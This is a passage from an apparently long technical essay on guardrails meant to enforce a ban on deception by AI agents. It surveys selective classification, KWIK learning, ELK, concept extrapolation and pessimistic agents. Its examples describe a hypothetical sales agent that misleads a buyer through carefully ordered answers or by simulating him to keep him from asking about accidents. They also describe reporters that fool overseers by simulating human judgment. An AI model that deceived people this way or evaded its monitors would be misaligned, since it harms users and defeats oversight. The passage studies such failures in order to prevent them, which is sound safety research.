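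When H is finite and the labels contain no errors, a simple algorithm is enough. The learner keeps every rule that fits the labels so far. If all these rules give the same answer for a new case, the learner gives that answer. Otherwise it replies "I don't know", sees the label, and discards the rules that got the case wrong. Each "I don't know" removes at least one rule, so the learner gives this reply at most |H| − 1 times. With the three rules for numbers, the limit is two. If the first case is 21 and the label is "no", "odd numbers" is discarded. If the next is 9 and the label is "yes", only "odd numbers from 3 to 19" remains, and the learner can answer every later case.

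This guarantee holds however the cases are chosen, even if an adversary chooses them. That suits a ban, because the cases that reach a guardrail depend on what the agent decides to try. The guarantee does assume that H contains the true rule. Li and colleagues list the case where it doesn't as an open problem.

The number of questions can be small or very large. In one of their examples, a bar has n regular customers, one of whom starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a certain other customer is there to keep the peace. With 20 customers there are 380 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so fewer than 380 questions are enough, but a learner that memorised the outcome for each possible group might need over a million.

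Conjunctions are much harder for a KWIK learner. These are rules of the form "a case is an instance if it has all of these features", where the learner doesn't know which of n features are on the list. A learner that may make mistakes can guess "no" whenever it is unsure, and will make at most n + 1 of them. A KWIK learner may need to say "don't know" a number of times that grows like 2^(n/2), which for n = 40 is about a million, up to a constant factor. Ward and co-authors' definition of deception is a conjunction, since all its conditions must hold. Under a ban on deception, guessing "no" means permitting the message, so each of that learner's mistakes lets a deception through. The KWIK learner's questions go largely to collecting examples of honest messages. With 40 features, the choice is therefore between a few dozen missed deceptions and, in the worst case, about a million needless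 refusals. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (2010) studies learners between these two, which may make a limited number of mistakes in return for saying "don't know" less often.

Noisy labels also increase the number of times the learner must say "don't know". If each label is yes with some fixed probability and no otherwise, Li and colleagues' algorithm needs (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ) observations to estimate that probability to within ε with confidence 1 − δ. For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, it must say "don't know" 185 times about a single kind of case.

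All of this requires someone who can answer the agent's questions. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues study an agent that has a mentor in an environment where some errors are permanent (*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, 2025). They prove that the agent's total shortfall in reward and its total number of questions can both grow more slowly than the number of steps, so it asks less and less often. The agent applies what it learns in one state to similar states, so for a ban on deception, someone would have to specify which conversations count as similar.

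### Zero error and the price in refusals

A guardrail that has no mentor to consult while it runs must learn from a fixed set of examples and decline any case they don't settle. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) analyse this setting in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. Their learner also keeps every rule that fits the examples and answers only when those rules all agree. If the true rule is among them, every answer the learner gives is correct.

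They also prove that no learner with the same certainty can answer more often. If another learner answers a case on which two surviving rules disagree, its answer could be wrong, because both rules fit every example and either could be the true one.

The remaining question is how often the learner refuses. Let m be the number of examples, drawn independently from the same source as the new cases, and let |F| be the number of rules. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of cases that the learner answers, called its coverage, satisfies

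$$\text{coverage}\;\ge\;1-\frac{1}{m}\left(|F|\ln 2+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

With 1,000 rules, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the learner is guaranteed to answer only 30% of cases. Raising that to 93% takes 10,000 examples. An ordinary learner that always answers has a bound with ln|F| in place of |F| ln 2, so the first 1,000 examples would give it an error rate of at most 1%. Removing that last 1% of errors can mean refusing many cases. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that some sets of rules force a learner to refuse this much, up to a constant factor.

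When the set of rules is infinite, the learner may have to refuse every new case. El-Yaniv and Wiener place the cases on two arcs that bulge towards each other, with a straight line between them separating the positive cases from the negative ones. Every new point on an arc falls outside the polygon formed by the earlier points on that arc, so some line fits all the examples and still puts the new point on the wrong side. The learner therefore refuses each new point, however many examples it has. The arcs are a contrived worst case. If the data come from a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, coverage approaches 100% as examples accumulate.

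Coverage counts every case on which the rules agree, but a guardrail enforcing a ban clears only the cases that all the rules classify as innocent, so the share of actions it permits can be much smaller. The coverage bound requires new cases to resemble the old ones, whereas the guarantee against errors holds for each case regardless of where it comes from. The guardrail will therefore refuse many actions from an agent that searches for unusual ones, but it will not wrongly clear any, provided that the true rule is in the set and the labels are right.

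The guarantee is weaker if no rule in the set is perfect. *Agnostic Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2011) shows that a learner can then match the best rule in the set on the cases it answers, though finding the right cases to decline is computationally hard. If that rule misses some deceptions, the learner may miss them too.

### Abstaining when the cases change

Much of the recent theory concerns learners whose new cases come from a different source than their examples. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gave the first substantial guarantees for arbitrary new cases, including ones picked by an adversary who knows the learner's algorithm. The learner sees the new cases without labels before it decides which to refuse. It has two guarantees, which researchers now call PQ learning. It refuses at most a small fraction of cases from the same source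 as its examples, and it answers wrongly on at most a small fraction of the new cases. The guarantee about errors is an average, so it can hold even if the learner wrongly clears a few cases among thousands. That would be fine for a rule about spam, but a ban on deception is supposed to stop every deception.

A lower limit on how many familiar cases a learner may refuse weakens the guarantee on its error on new cases. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a learner that refuses at most a fraction η of familiar cases an error bound of (λ + e)/η on the new cases it accepts, where e is its error on the training source and λ is a slack term. If λ + e is 0.002, a 5% refusal limit gives an error bound of 4%, and a 20% limit gives a bound of 1%.

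In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove that letting the learner reject a whole batch of new cases when something seems to have changed doesn't make its task easier. Any efficient method for rejecting batches can be turned into an efficient method for rejecting single cases, as long as neither may assume anything about how the training cases are distributed. Both tasks are at least as hard as a problem that has been open for decades, even for threshold rules, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. However, a learner can learn threshold rules efficiently if, before seeing the new cases, it can ask for the labels of cases of its own choosing.

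A guardrail faces a stream of cases, some ordinary and some planted. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, study a learner in this position. Mistakes count on every case, but a refusal counts against the learner only on ordinary cases. Their bounds depend on the VC dimension d, which is the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible combination. (Rules of the form "anything above this cutoff" have d = 1, because no cutoff puts the smaller of two numbers in and leaves the larger one out.)

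If the learner knows how ordinary cases are distributed, the bound for d = 1 and 10,000 cases is at most 32 mistakes and an average of at most two refusals of ordinary cases. If it doesn't know the distribution, and the planted cases were fixed in advance, the best possible balance for T cases is about √(dT) of each, or roughly a hundred mistakes and a hundred refusals in the same example. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) had already shown that the total can't be of a lower order than √T. The learner can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, but Blanchard and colleagues prove a matching limit on this trade-off. The extreme with few mistakes is the one that matters for a ban. In the worst case, a learner that keeps its expected mistakes below a certain constant, however long the stream runs, must refuse a constant share of all ordinary cases.

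Consulting every surviving rule may also be impractical. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) studies an agent that imitates an expert and has to stop before it goes wrong in an environment that works differently from the one it trained in. The agent follows one policy that fits the demonstrations, checks it at every step against a few others that also fit, and stops at the first disagreement. A few checkers are enough because, if 20 checkers and one rival policy all come from the same pool, each is equally likely to be the first to diverge from the policy the agent follows. The rival therefore diverges before every checker at most one time in 21. A game-theoretic argument extends this to whichever rival turns out to be the true expert. The method requires recordings of the states that the expert passes through in the new environment, and it bounds only average regret, so here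 too a rare violation can go undetected.

### Vague concepts and acceptable sharpenings

These learners all assume that a disputed case has a right label which they don't yet know. A vague concept may have no right label at its edges. Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, sets out the classic puzzle, known as the sorites. A man one metre tall is not tall, and a tenth of a millimetre never turns a man who isn't tall into one who is, so by repeating the step we can prove that nobody is tall. (A learner that keeps extending its concept to slightly less familiar cases is open to the same slide.)

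The philosopher Kit Fine developed supervaluationism, one of the main responses, in 1975. He considers all the acceptable ways of making a vague word precise. Each sharpening of "tall" sets a cutoff and must respect the clear cases and obvious connections, such as that anyone taller than a tall man is also tall. A sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable sharpening, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. The puzzle then fails because every sharpening has some step at which a tenth of a millimetre makes the difference.

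This is the unanimity test with "acceptable sharpening" in place of "surviving rule". The parallel shows that a list of separate verdicts would lose the connections between cases. In the number game, 9 and 21 are both undecided, but "if 21 is an instance, so is 9" is true under all three rules. A learner that keeps the rules can therefore conclude that 9 is an instance as soon as it learns that 21 is.

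The main objection to supervaluationism is that it makes some strange sentences true. "There is an exact height at which men become tall" is true on every sharpening, since each has its own cutoff, yet it is not true of any particular height that it is the cutoff. Critics argue that if such a height exists, there should be a true answer to which height it is, and that the theory has brought back the sharp boundary it was meant to avoid. This objection matters little for a guardrail, which has to classify particular actions but doesn't have to establish whether a boundary exists.

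A more serious objection for a guardrail is that "acceptable" is vague too. Hampton plots judgments of 482 items in 17 categories, and the share of people who count an item as a member rises smoothly with how typical it is, with no point on the curve that marks where the borderline cases begin. Suppose a designer treats each person's usage as one acceptable reading, and clears an action only if everyone on a panel agrees that it isn't deceptive. If one person in a hundred would call the action deceptive, a panel of 10 clears it 90% of the time, a panel of 100 clears it 37% of the time, and a panel of 500 almost never does. The result then depends on the panel size the designer chose rather than on the concept of deception.

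Vagueness also causes problems for a learner that asks about uncertain cases. If one competent judge says that 9 is an instance and another says that it isn't, no rule fits both answers and the KWIK learner runs out of hypotheses. The judges' answers don't supply a missing fact, so someone has to decide how the ban will treat such cases, much as the diamond-maker's programmers had to decide about carbon-14.

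### Defining the concept by a procedure

Discussing the burrito problem, Christiano distinguished two things people might hope for. They might have no test for burritos and hope that the system extends the word to new cases as they intend. Or they might define a burrito as whatever some identification process, one they could actually run, would accept given enough time, and hope only that the system predicts this process without mistakes. He felt hopeless about the first project and thought the second largely didn't need a special theory of conservative concepts. If "definitely a burrito" is easy to learn, a system rewarded whenever the process accepts its product can already do well by sticking to definite burritos.

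The learning results fit the second project better, because a runnable procedure labels every case, and the learner can obtain any label by asking. The Alignment Forum post *reliable prediction* applies this approach to human answers, with a learner that would predict them where its predictions are reliable and collect more answers elsewhere. The post prefers KWIK to ordinary active learning, in which the learner picks the most informative questions, because those questions tend to be weird.

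Yudkowsky mostly doubted the judging process itself, which might not recognise a poison that its builders had never heard of. The system might also find a strange object whose appearance made the judges certain that it was a burrito. Christiano answered that the judge may need to be only modestly more capable than the system it judges. If it examines 1% of the system's plans, it can use 50 times the system's resources on each and still use only half as much as the system overall. It can also examine plans before the system carries them out, and inspect the computation behind them. Checking 1% of plans may well be enough to train a system, but a guardrail has to assess every action, so it would depend on predictions of the judge's verdicts for the other 99%.

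Deception is awkward to define in this way. Suppose "deceptive" means whatever a panel would call deceptive after a week with the transcript and the seller's files. This definition is clear and usable, but it would not count a seller as deceptive if he were good enough to fool the panel too.

### Rules that take different inputs

To test whether the surviving rules agree on a case, the learner has to apply all of them to it. Li and colleagues' algorithm combines several families of rules and requests a label when the families disagree, but every family must have the same inputs and outputs. Goel and colleagues let the new environment behave in any way, as long as it has the same states and actions as the old one. El-Yaniv and Wiener's rules all classify points in one space, as do Blanchard and colleagues'.

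The sales agent's models don't meet this condition, because Model A's test uses the buyer's beliefs and Model B's uses only a message. The two tests can't be compared on a given state until something maps the states of one model to those of the other. De Blanc's maps do this, but they return probabilities, so the designer would have to add a threshold to get yes-or-no verdicts before checking whether they are unanimous.

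Some methods compare only what models do. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) combines k generative models, and the designer trusts that s of them are safe. It draws a candidate output from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities the models give that output, divided by the average of all k. If three models give a message probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0, the method accepts it 64% of the time when s is 2 and never when s is 1. It abstains after a set number of rejected draws. The models must have the same possible outputs, but they don't need to share any concepts. However, the method measures only how likely each model is to send a message, which is informative about deception only if enough of the models rarely deceive.

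The rules could also share an input if each took the agent's complete record of actions and observations, but that would draw the boundary around sense data again. A cautious boundary has to go around the causes of that data, and rival ontologies describe those causes differently.

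## Thought experiments on extending a cautious concept to unfamiliar cases

A guardrail that declines every unfamiliar case gets less useful as the agent it checks becomes more inventive. A better one would extend its concept to new cases without ever approving a bad one. Nobody has built such a guardrail, so most of the debate about whether it is possible relies on thought experiments, the best known of which concerns a diamond in a vault.

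### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI system that runs a building full of sensors and actuators to protect a diamond from thieves. One part of the system, the predictor, uses the video so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. Another part searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Many of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge only the video. A plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake looks just as good to them as one that keeps the diamond safe.

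To predict the video correctly, the predictor must somehow account for the swap. Christiano and colleagues want to extract this information with a second component, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They call the general problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

The reporter has to translate between ontologies. A person may think of the diamond's location as a single variable, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor may instead have a separate variable for what is at each point in space. A reporter that Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator searches those points for the diamond and describes its location in the person's terms. Another possible reporter, the human simulator, works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions.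 Designers can train only on cases where people know the answer, and the two reporters agree on those cases. They disagree when a plan fools people, which is when the reporter is needed. If people make any mistakes in labelling the training cases, the human simulator fits the labels better because it copies the mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues look for ways to favour the direct translator, and then for a counterexample to each. Designers could penalise complexity, since the human simulator must contain a whole model of human reasoning while the direct translator needs only a few definitions. But those definitions get longer as the predictor's ontology moves further from ours, such as from solid bodies to molecules, atoms and then fields, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. Designers could also try to teach people the predictor's ontology. But in the worst case, the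 model that predicts best has no variable for diamonds, and people who adopted it could no longer label anything except the video.

The car sale raises the same problem. A direct translator would report whether the seller left the buyer with a false belief. A human simulator would report whether an auditor reading the transcript would think so, and the seller's true but carefully ordered answers might well satisfy the auditor.

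Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a version of this worry. An evaluator rewards an agent for giving the answer that the evaluator thinks most likely. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an agent could learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally under all conditions simulates the evaluator. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, the result may still be an agent that simulates the evaluator. This can happen if the evaluator would err in some other situation and the training method does not favor any of the agents that do equally well in training. For example, an engineer may label every training snippet of code correctly but miss a subtle flaw in code the agent sees later.

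This theorem shows that training can produce the simulator, not that it is likely to. It covers only methods that judge agents by their behaviour, so inspecting an agent's internal computation might still help. It also assumes that the agent and its trainers use the same variables, so it does not cover a predictor with no variable for diamonds. Friedl and colleagues ask what would count as an honest answer when the question is about something absent from the agent's world model.

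Their definition of honesty is also too weak for a ban, because it counts an answer as honest if the agent considers it the most probable one. An agent that thinks a message has a 40% chance of being deceptive is therefore honest when it answers "not deceptive", but a guardrail that allows at most a 5% chance of deception should block the message.

A cautious reporter could keep both the direct translator and the human simulator as candidates, and answer yes only when both do. It would then reject plans that fool people, because the direct translator would answer no. Selective classifiers use the same unanimity test to avoid errors. The test works only if the direct translator is among the candidates.

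### From one new case to a complete oracle

Suppose someone found a method that reliably trains cautious reporters from easy cases. Some readers of the ELK report argued that such a method would be too good to be true. They start with a yes-or-no question, a set C of cases in which it has a true answer, and an "easy set" of cases that people can recognise as easy and answer perfectly. They assume that the method has two guarantees:

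- **Safety.** The reporter never answers yes when the true answer is no. It may answer no when the true answer is yes.
- **Generalisation.** The reporter answers yes to at least one case outside the easy set.

Each guarantee is trivial to meet without the other. A reporter that memorised the training cases and refused everything else would be safe, and one that answered at random would sometimes say yes to new cases. For a ban, the question could be "Is this action free of deception?", and a yes would clear the action.

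The argument then runs as follows:

1. People label cases from the easy set. Designers train a predictor and use the method to find a reporter.
2. By the generalisation guarantee, the reporter says yes to some case outside the easy set. By the safety guarantee, this answer is correct.
3. The designers can therefore add the case to the easy set, as reliably as if a person had labelled it.
4. They train another predictor, perhaps on different sensor data, and find another reporter using the larger set. Neither reporter ever says yes wrongly, so the designers can trust a yes from either.
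5. They repeat the process for as long as they can find a predictor whose computation supports a further safe extension.

Suppose such a predictor exists whenever the reporters are still missing a true yes. Then the process can stop only when they have found every true yes. Any case they still decline must be a true no, so the designers would have used a narrow set of labels to get reporters that together answer every question in C correctly.

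The proponents think this is unreasonable because extending a concept is partly a decision about what people want. One of them had been at a paragliding event where the organisers distinguished licensed pilots from unlicensed ones. A very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a local licence. The organisers could have classed him either way, and chose according to what they needed the distinction for. An oracle that answered such questions for us would have to know our purposes, but its training labels were only answers to plain factual questions, so the proponents ask where it got that information.

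They don't claim to have proved that anything is impossible. They found no formal contradiction in the oracle and did not show that the process would converge to it. They also target only automatic methods that work from a narrow set of labels. People might still study a predictor piece by piece until they understood it well enough to find their own concepts in it.

### The mirror-imaged diamond and the mirror-imaged dog

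The proponents argue that knowing when to stop extending a concept also requires knowing what people value, and they illustrate this with mirror images. They are answering the obvious objection that a sensible method would stop before it reached cases like the foreign pilot.

Suppose the vault's system carries out a plan that turns the diamond into its mirror image. The diamond is still in the vault, and its owner has no reason to complain. Now suppose a robot surgeon does the same to someone's dog. The dog's organs all work and it looks healthy, but it will starve. Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and the mirror-imaged dog could not digest any food on Earth. Even an autopsy would puzzle an owner who had never heard of this, since every organ would look normal.

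A system that has learned the concepts "the diamond is in the vault" and "the dog is healthy" should ignore some changes to either object, such as moving it across the room. Mirror-imaging is just as simple geometrically, but it is harmless to the diamond and fatal to the dog. Programmers could tell the system to reject all mirror-imaging, but it would then refuse to mirror the diamond for no reason, and they would need another rule for the next strange transformation.

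The example makes a good case against stopping rules based on geometry or on how unusual something looks, but it is less convincing about values. A perfect diamond crystal has the same structure as its mirror image, and whether a dog can digest its dinner is a question of biochemistry. A predictor that knew both facts could tell the cases apart. The proponents grant that asking "Will the dog be able to eat?" would expose the plan, so much of the problem is knowing which questions to ask.

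Deciding which facts matter depends partly on values. Suppose a jeweller has engraved a serial number on the diamond, and the mirror image has the number backwards. A collector who needs the number to match a certificate may say his diamond is gone, while someone who wants a bright stone for a ring won't care. Both could agree on every physical fact about the diamond. Similarly, if a shop sold mirror-image dog food, the dog could live a long life, but its owner would have to decide whether a dog that depends on one supplier counts as healthy.

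### Where the iteration can break

One critic objected that the argument changes the meaning of C halfway through. At the start, C contains only cases in which the question has a clear answer. By the end, the oracle seems mysterious because it gives answers in cases like the foreign pilot's, which should never have been in C. If C excludes such cases, the oracle needs no special insight into our values, but if C includes them, it was implausible from the start that a suitable predictor would always exist.

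This objection seems right about the logic. It also fits the ELK report, which deliberately sets borderline cases aside. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a powerful AI might not need to judge such cases, because if it is unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong. Another critic suggested that a reporter could answer "ambiguous", and a planner could look for plans that get a definite yes.

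However, a guardrail has to respond to whatever the agent proposes, so it can't define cases out of C. In an ambiguous case, the reporter only has to withhold a yes, and it may do that for any reason, including ignorance. It doesn't have to recognise that the case is ambiguous, a requirement that the proponents would say brings back the problem of knowing when to stop.

Another objection is that repetition creates no information. By Bayes' rule, once a learner has drawn every conclusion that the original labels support, it can't learn anything more from labels it generates itself. The proponents agree, but reply that each round might be another step in a long calculation of what the original labels imply. In their view, the open question is how much those labels imply.

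The unanimity learners discussed earlier can safely go beyond their training set, but they gain nothing from a second round that uses their own labels as examples. In the number game, all three surviving rules agree that 8 is not an instance of the concept, so adding 8 to the examples with the label "no" eliminates none of the rules and leaves 21 as disputed as before. To continue, the learner would have to consider fewer rules. It could clear 21 by dropping "odd numbers", for instance, but that is safe only if someone knows that the teacher didn't mean that rule.

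This suggests an answer to the proponents' question about where the information comes from. A new predictor can bring in new facts about the world, but the safety guarantee must hold again each time, which means assuming that each new reporter respects the intended concept. One commenter similarly said that the information comes from assuming that a true boundary exists and that generalisation keeps improving while staying safe. The proponents replied that anyone who rejects the oracle must give up one of those assumptions. In the number game, the assumption about generalisation fails, but only after the first round, and a guardrail that extends the concept only once could still be useful.

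A system can also make steady progress without ever becoming a complete oracle. Suppose it has to judge whether an essay in Hungarian is about astrology, and at first it can classify only simple essays of under 100,000 characters. It could improve by deleting a space from the end of a longer essay and trying again. Each round solves some new cases, since the system can handle one more trailing space than before. Even after infinitely many rounds, though, it can classify only essays that are short and simple apart from their trailing spaces.

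The proponents accepted that they might need a stronger guarantee, such as solving a fixed percentage of the remaining cases in each round. At 10% a round, fewer than 1% of the cases would remain after 44 rounds. But a method that always solves 10% of the remaining cases is much less plausible than one that always solves one new case. If C is finite, solving one new case a round is enough in principle, but it may take longer than the universe has existed.

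All of this assumes that the reporter never makes a mistake. Another critic imagined a machine with 20 on-off controls, which gives about a million possible states, half of them safe. If the system labels the safe states one at a time and gets one in 1,024 wrong, it will make about 512 mistakes, and later rounds will treat them as facts. The proponents suggested training several reporters and accepting a case only if every reporter's answer is yes. This helps if their errors are independent, because three reporters that each miss one deception in 100 would then all miss the same one only once in a million.

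But reporters trained on the same examples tend to make the same errors. If all three miss the same deceptions, the rate stays at one in 100. The proponents suggested giving each reporter a different kind of sensor, such as a camera, a microphone or a laser scanner. A critic answered that no two sets of sensor data are completely independent, if only because the same laws of physics produced both. In the case of deception, a seller who controls the conversation, the paperwork and the timing of the sale can mislead both a reporter that reads transcripts and one that reads files.

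Perhaps the most serious challenge doesn't depend on iteration. If the labels and background information are compatible with two different answers to a new case, a method that never gives a wrong yes must decline the case, as a zero-error selective classifier must. The proponents objected that this reasoning would also rule out ordinary machine learning, since photographs of cats and dogs never prove that the teacher meant cats and dogs. But the safety guarantee, unlike ordinary classification, allows no errors. The challenge therefore shows that a perfectly safe method can't go beyond what its labels and assumptions settle. It leaves open how much they settle, which may be a lot for some concepts.

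### Concept extrapolation

In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an AXRP interview, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong tells Daniel Filan that he thinks AI systems will have to extend human concepts and that researchers should study how to do it well. Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman call it "model splintering" when a concept that works in one world model breaks down in another. "Concept extrapolation" means carrying the concept across to the new model, and "value extrapolation" means doing this for a goal or preference.

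Some concepts have only one natural successor, such as inertial mass, which made sense in Newton's physics and has a recognisable version in relativity. Other concepts have several. The everyday idea of temperature led both to a precise quantity in physics and to the study of how people feel heat and cold. Armstrong sees a continuum from a car in a new colour, which is obviously still a car, to changes of ontology where it is unclear what to do.

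He recommends that the system generate several candidate extensions before anyone chooses between them. Suppose it learns from labelled images in which every smiling face has "happy" written on it and every other face has "sad". These images don't determine whether the label depends on the face or the word. If the system later sees unlabelled images of smiling faces with "sad" written on them, it can learn that the face and the word don't always match, and that it should consider both readings. Unlabelled data can therefore show that a concept has split. This is more useful than labels the system generates itself, which only repeat what it has already learned.

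Armstrong thinks the harder task is getting the right interpretation onto the system's list of candidates. If a system is unsure whether people want happy humans or only videos of happy humans, he considers most of the problem solved. Someone can then tell it the answer, or it can be conservative and look for outcomes that are good under both interpretations. But he sees asking people as a stopgap for current systems and doesn't expect it to work for AI much smarter than humans.

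One conservative method Armstrong mentions is to add the logarithms of the candidates' scores. Applied to a ban, this would let a high score on one reading make up for a low score on another. Suppose action A has a 0.95 chance of complying under one reading and 0.3 under another, while action B has a 0.5 chance under each. Adding logarithms ranks the actions by the product of their scores, so A ranks higher, at 0.285 to 0.25. Ranking them by their lower score would favor B. Armstrong calls conservative combination a placeholder.

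Filan pressed him on contrived candidates. The Bitcoin blockchain, a record of transactions, keeps getting longer, so the world is always in a state nobody has seen before. One candidate extension of "I want more money in my account" is that Filan wants more money until the blockchain reaches some length, and less money after that. This candidate fits all the evidence so far, but it will directly oppose the ordinary reading once the blockchain gets that long, and no compromise can then satisfy both. As in the number game, if such candidates were kept, a guardrail that allows only actions acceptable under every reading would allow almost nothing.

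Armstrong replied that human preferences don't suddenly reverse for no reason, and that a system should ignore such candidates unless it sees evidence for them. The system could penalise complicated readings, but he didn't want to rely on that alone and also wanted it to use people's preferences about their own preferences. Almost anyone would say that the length of the blockchain shouldn't change what they care about. Programmers could supply some of this knowledge by building in a rule against unexplained reversals.

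In his reply, Armstrong concedes much of the iteration argument. He agrees that extending concepts safely requires information about what people value, but he expects designers to supply it, whereas the argument's proponents considered a method that had none. He says that no theory shows that extrapolation must succeed or must fail. As an encouraging example, he cites the extension of "all men are created equal" to votes for women. That extension went far beyond what the original writers intended, but it took well over a century of argument among people who could challenge each step.

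### A ban on deception and new means of influence

Suppose the sales agent gets a new tool that can simulate the buyer in detail thousands of times and find the wording, tone and timing that will keep him from thinking to ask about accidents. He never comes to believe that the car is undamaged, because the question never occurs to him. In all the agent's training examples, buyers who weren't deceived were also able to think about what mattered to them. The tool separates these two features, so the concept has splintered.

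At least two readings of "deception" fit the old examples. The first requires a false belief, so it allows the new tactic. The second includes preventing someone from noticing what he would want to check, so it forbids the tactic. A cautious guardrail that keeps both readings will block the tactic. But it will include the second reading only if the designers' method for generating candidate readings produces it, which is why Armstrong's emphasis on generating candidates matters for a ban.

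The agent could also use the simulation honestly, to find the clearest way to explain the repair bill. A frozen concept that excludes everything unfamiliar would block this too, just as a rule against mirror images would needlessly reject the diamond. To permit the explanation and forbid the distraction, the guardrail must reflect why people object to deception. Old examples may not show why they object, because nobody had to distinguish between these uses before.

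The iteration argument also shows how such a guardrail could go wrong gradually. It might correctly clear the honest explanation and add it to its own training set. A later version might then learn that messages chosen by simulation are acceptable, and clear the distraction as well. Designers should therefore keep human judgments separate from the guardrail's own clearances, and retrain only on the human judgments. The people judging would also need to see how the agent used the simulation, because with only the transcript they would be in the same position as the vault's owner watching the video.

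Christiano and colleagues suggest that a different kind of question, what caused something to look normal, may help with unfamiliar methods. Suppose Bob says that Paris is the capital of France. People assume that he learned this at school and remembered it. If a tiny machine has replaced that part of his brain and produces the answer for him, that explanation is plainly wrong. The reporter only has to indicate that the usual explanation is false, without explaining how the machine works. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* follows up by looking for a way to distinguish a diamond that really stays in the vault from one that only appears to.

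For the car sale, the guardrail could ask whether the buyer decided the way he would assume he did, by considering the car's history and price. If the agent had steered him away from the car's history, the answer would be no, even if nobody had yet decided whether to call this deception. The test has limits. Christiano and colleagues would not expect a reporter to object if tiny machines influenced Bob's choice of a random number, because people have no detailed explanation of such choices that the influence would contradict. Much of a buyer's decision, such as the part that depends on a passing mood or a liking for the colour, may be more like picking a random number than naming the capital of France.

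## Theorems about acting on the most cautious plausible model

Suppose a guardrail blocks any message from the sales agent that has more than a 0.3 probability of deceiving the buyer. The weighted average over the three models is 0.2885, so a guardrail that averages lets the agent's carefully ordered answers through. Model A gives 0.9, so a guardrail that follows the worst-case rule blocks them. A small change in the weights would reverse the averaging guardrail's decision. Moving 0.02 of weight from Model B to Model A would raise the average to 0.306, and both guardrails would block the answers.

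Bengio and colleagues compare the two rules using a committee whose members have theories that fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging gives every member an equal vote. If the member who is right puts the probability of harm at 0.9 and nine others put it at 0.05, the average is only 0.135. The highest estimate can't be lower than the right member's, so it is a safe upper limit on the probability of harm whichever member is right.

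Acting on the most cautious plausible model works only if the set of plausible models includes the true one. But if the set included every contrived model, the agent would reject every action, so the set must also exclude most other models.

### The pessimistic agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that adds models to a plausible set in descending order of posterior weight until their total weight exceeds a fixed share β. For the car sale, the order is B, A, C. With β = 0.5 the set contains only Model B, and with β = 0.8 it contains B and A.

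The agent then chooses a policy, which is a complete plan for how to act after any history. Each model ν gives each policy π a value V, which is the expected future reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, with later rewards counting for less. The agent picks the policy whose lowest value across the plausible set is highest:

$$\pi^\beta=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal M^\beta} V_\nu^{\pi}$$

If one sales plan is worth 0.9 under Model B and 0.1 under Model A, and another is worth 0.5 under Model B and 0.4 under Model A, the agent picks the second. It avoids disasters only because some plausible model predicts that they would reduce its reward, since it has no ban to obey.

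An agent this cautious would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, which may be a person or a policy that the designers trust. At each step the agent samples one world model and one model of the mentor according to their posterior weights, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. The mentor chooses the action if this value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the agent's worst-case value is zero.

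Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, while the probability of deferring approaches zero. They give no rate for either. The agent can also do better than the mentor rather than just copy it. In one example, heads earns 1, tails earns 1/2, and the mentor flips a fair coin. For any β, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

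### Respecting precedent

The main safety theorem concerns an event E that has never happened. With high probability, the agent will never be the first to make it happen, although the mentor might be. The bound depends on μ_E, a twin of the true model. The twin makes the same predictions as the true model until E happens, and from then on it predicts a reward of zero forever. If w(μ_E) is the twin's prior weight,

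$$P(\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ first})\;\ge\;1-\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

Until E happens, the twin and the true model assign the same probability to all the data, so Bayes' rule keeps their weights in a fixed ratio. Misleading data can lower both weights, but the probability that the true model's weight ever falls to 1/c of its prior is at most 1/c. As long as the twin's weight is more than 1 − β, the twin must be in the plausible set, because the models outside the set have a total weight of less than 1 − β. Any policy whose next action brings about E then has a worst-case value of zero. The agent either prefers another policy or, if every policy has a worst-case value of zero, defers to the mentor.

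This protection requires extreme pessimism. If the twin has a prior of one in a million, limiting the risk to 1% means setting β to 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long initial period under the mentor's control could raise the weights, and the posterior at the end of that period would then serve as the new prior.

The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The true model is among the agent's models and has a positive prior.
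- The agent's models include every model that a program can run within certain limits on time and memory.
- A program working within slightly tighter time limits can decide whether a given action completes E.

Designers don't have to write that program or even think of E, because the agent's model class contains every model of that complexity, including the twin. One value of β also protects against many events, because every failure depends on the same fall in the true model's weight.

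### Deception as an event in a history

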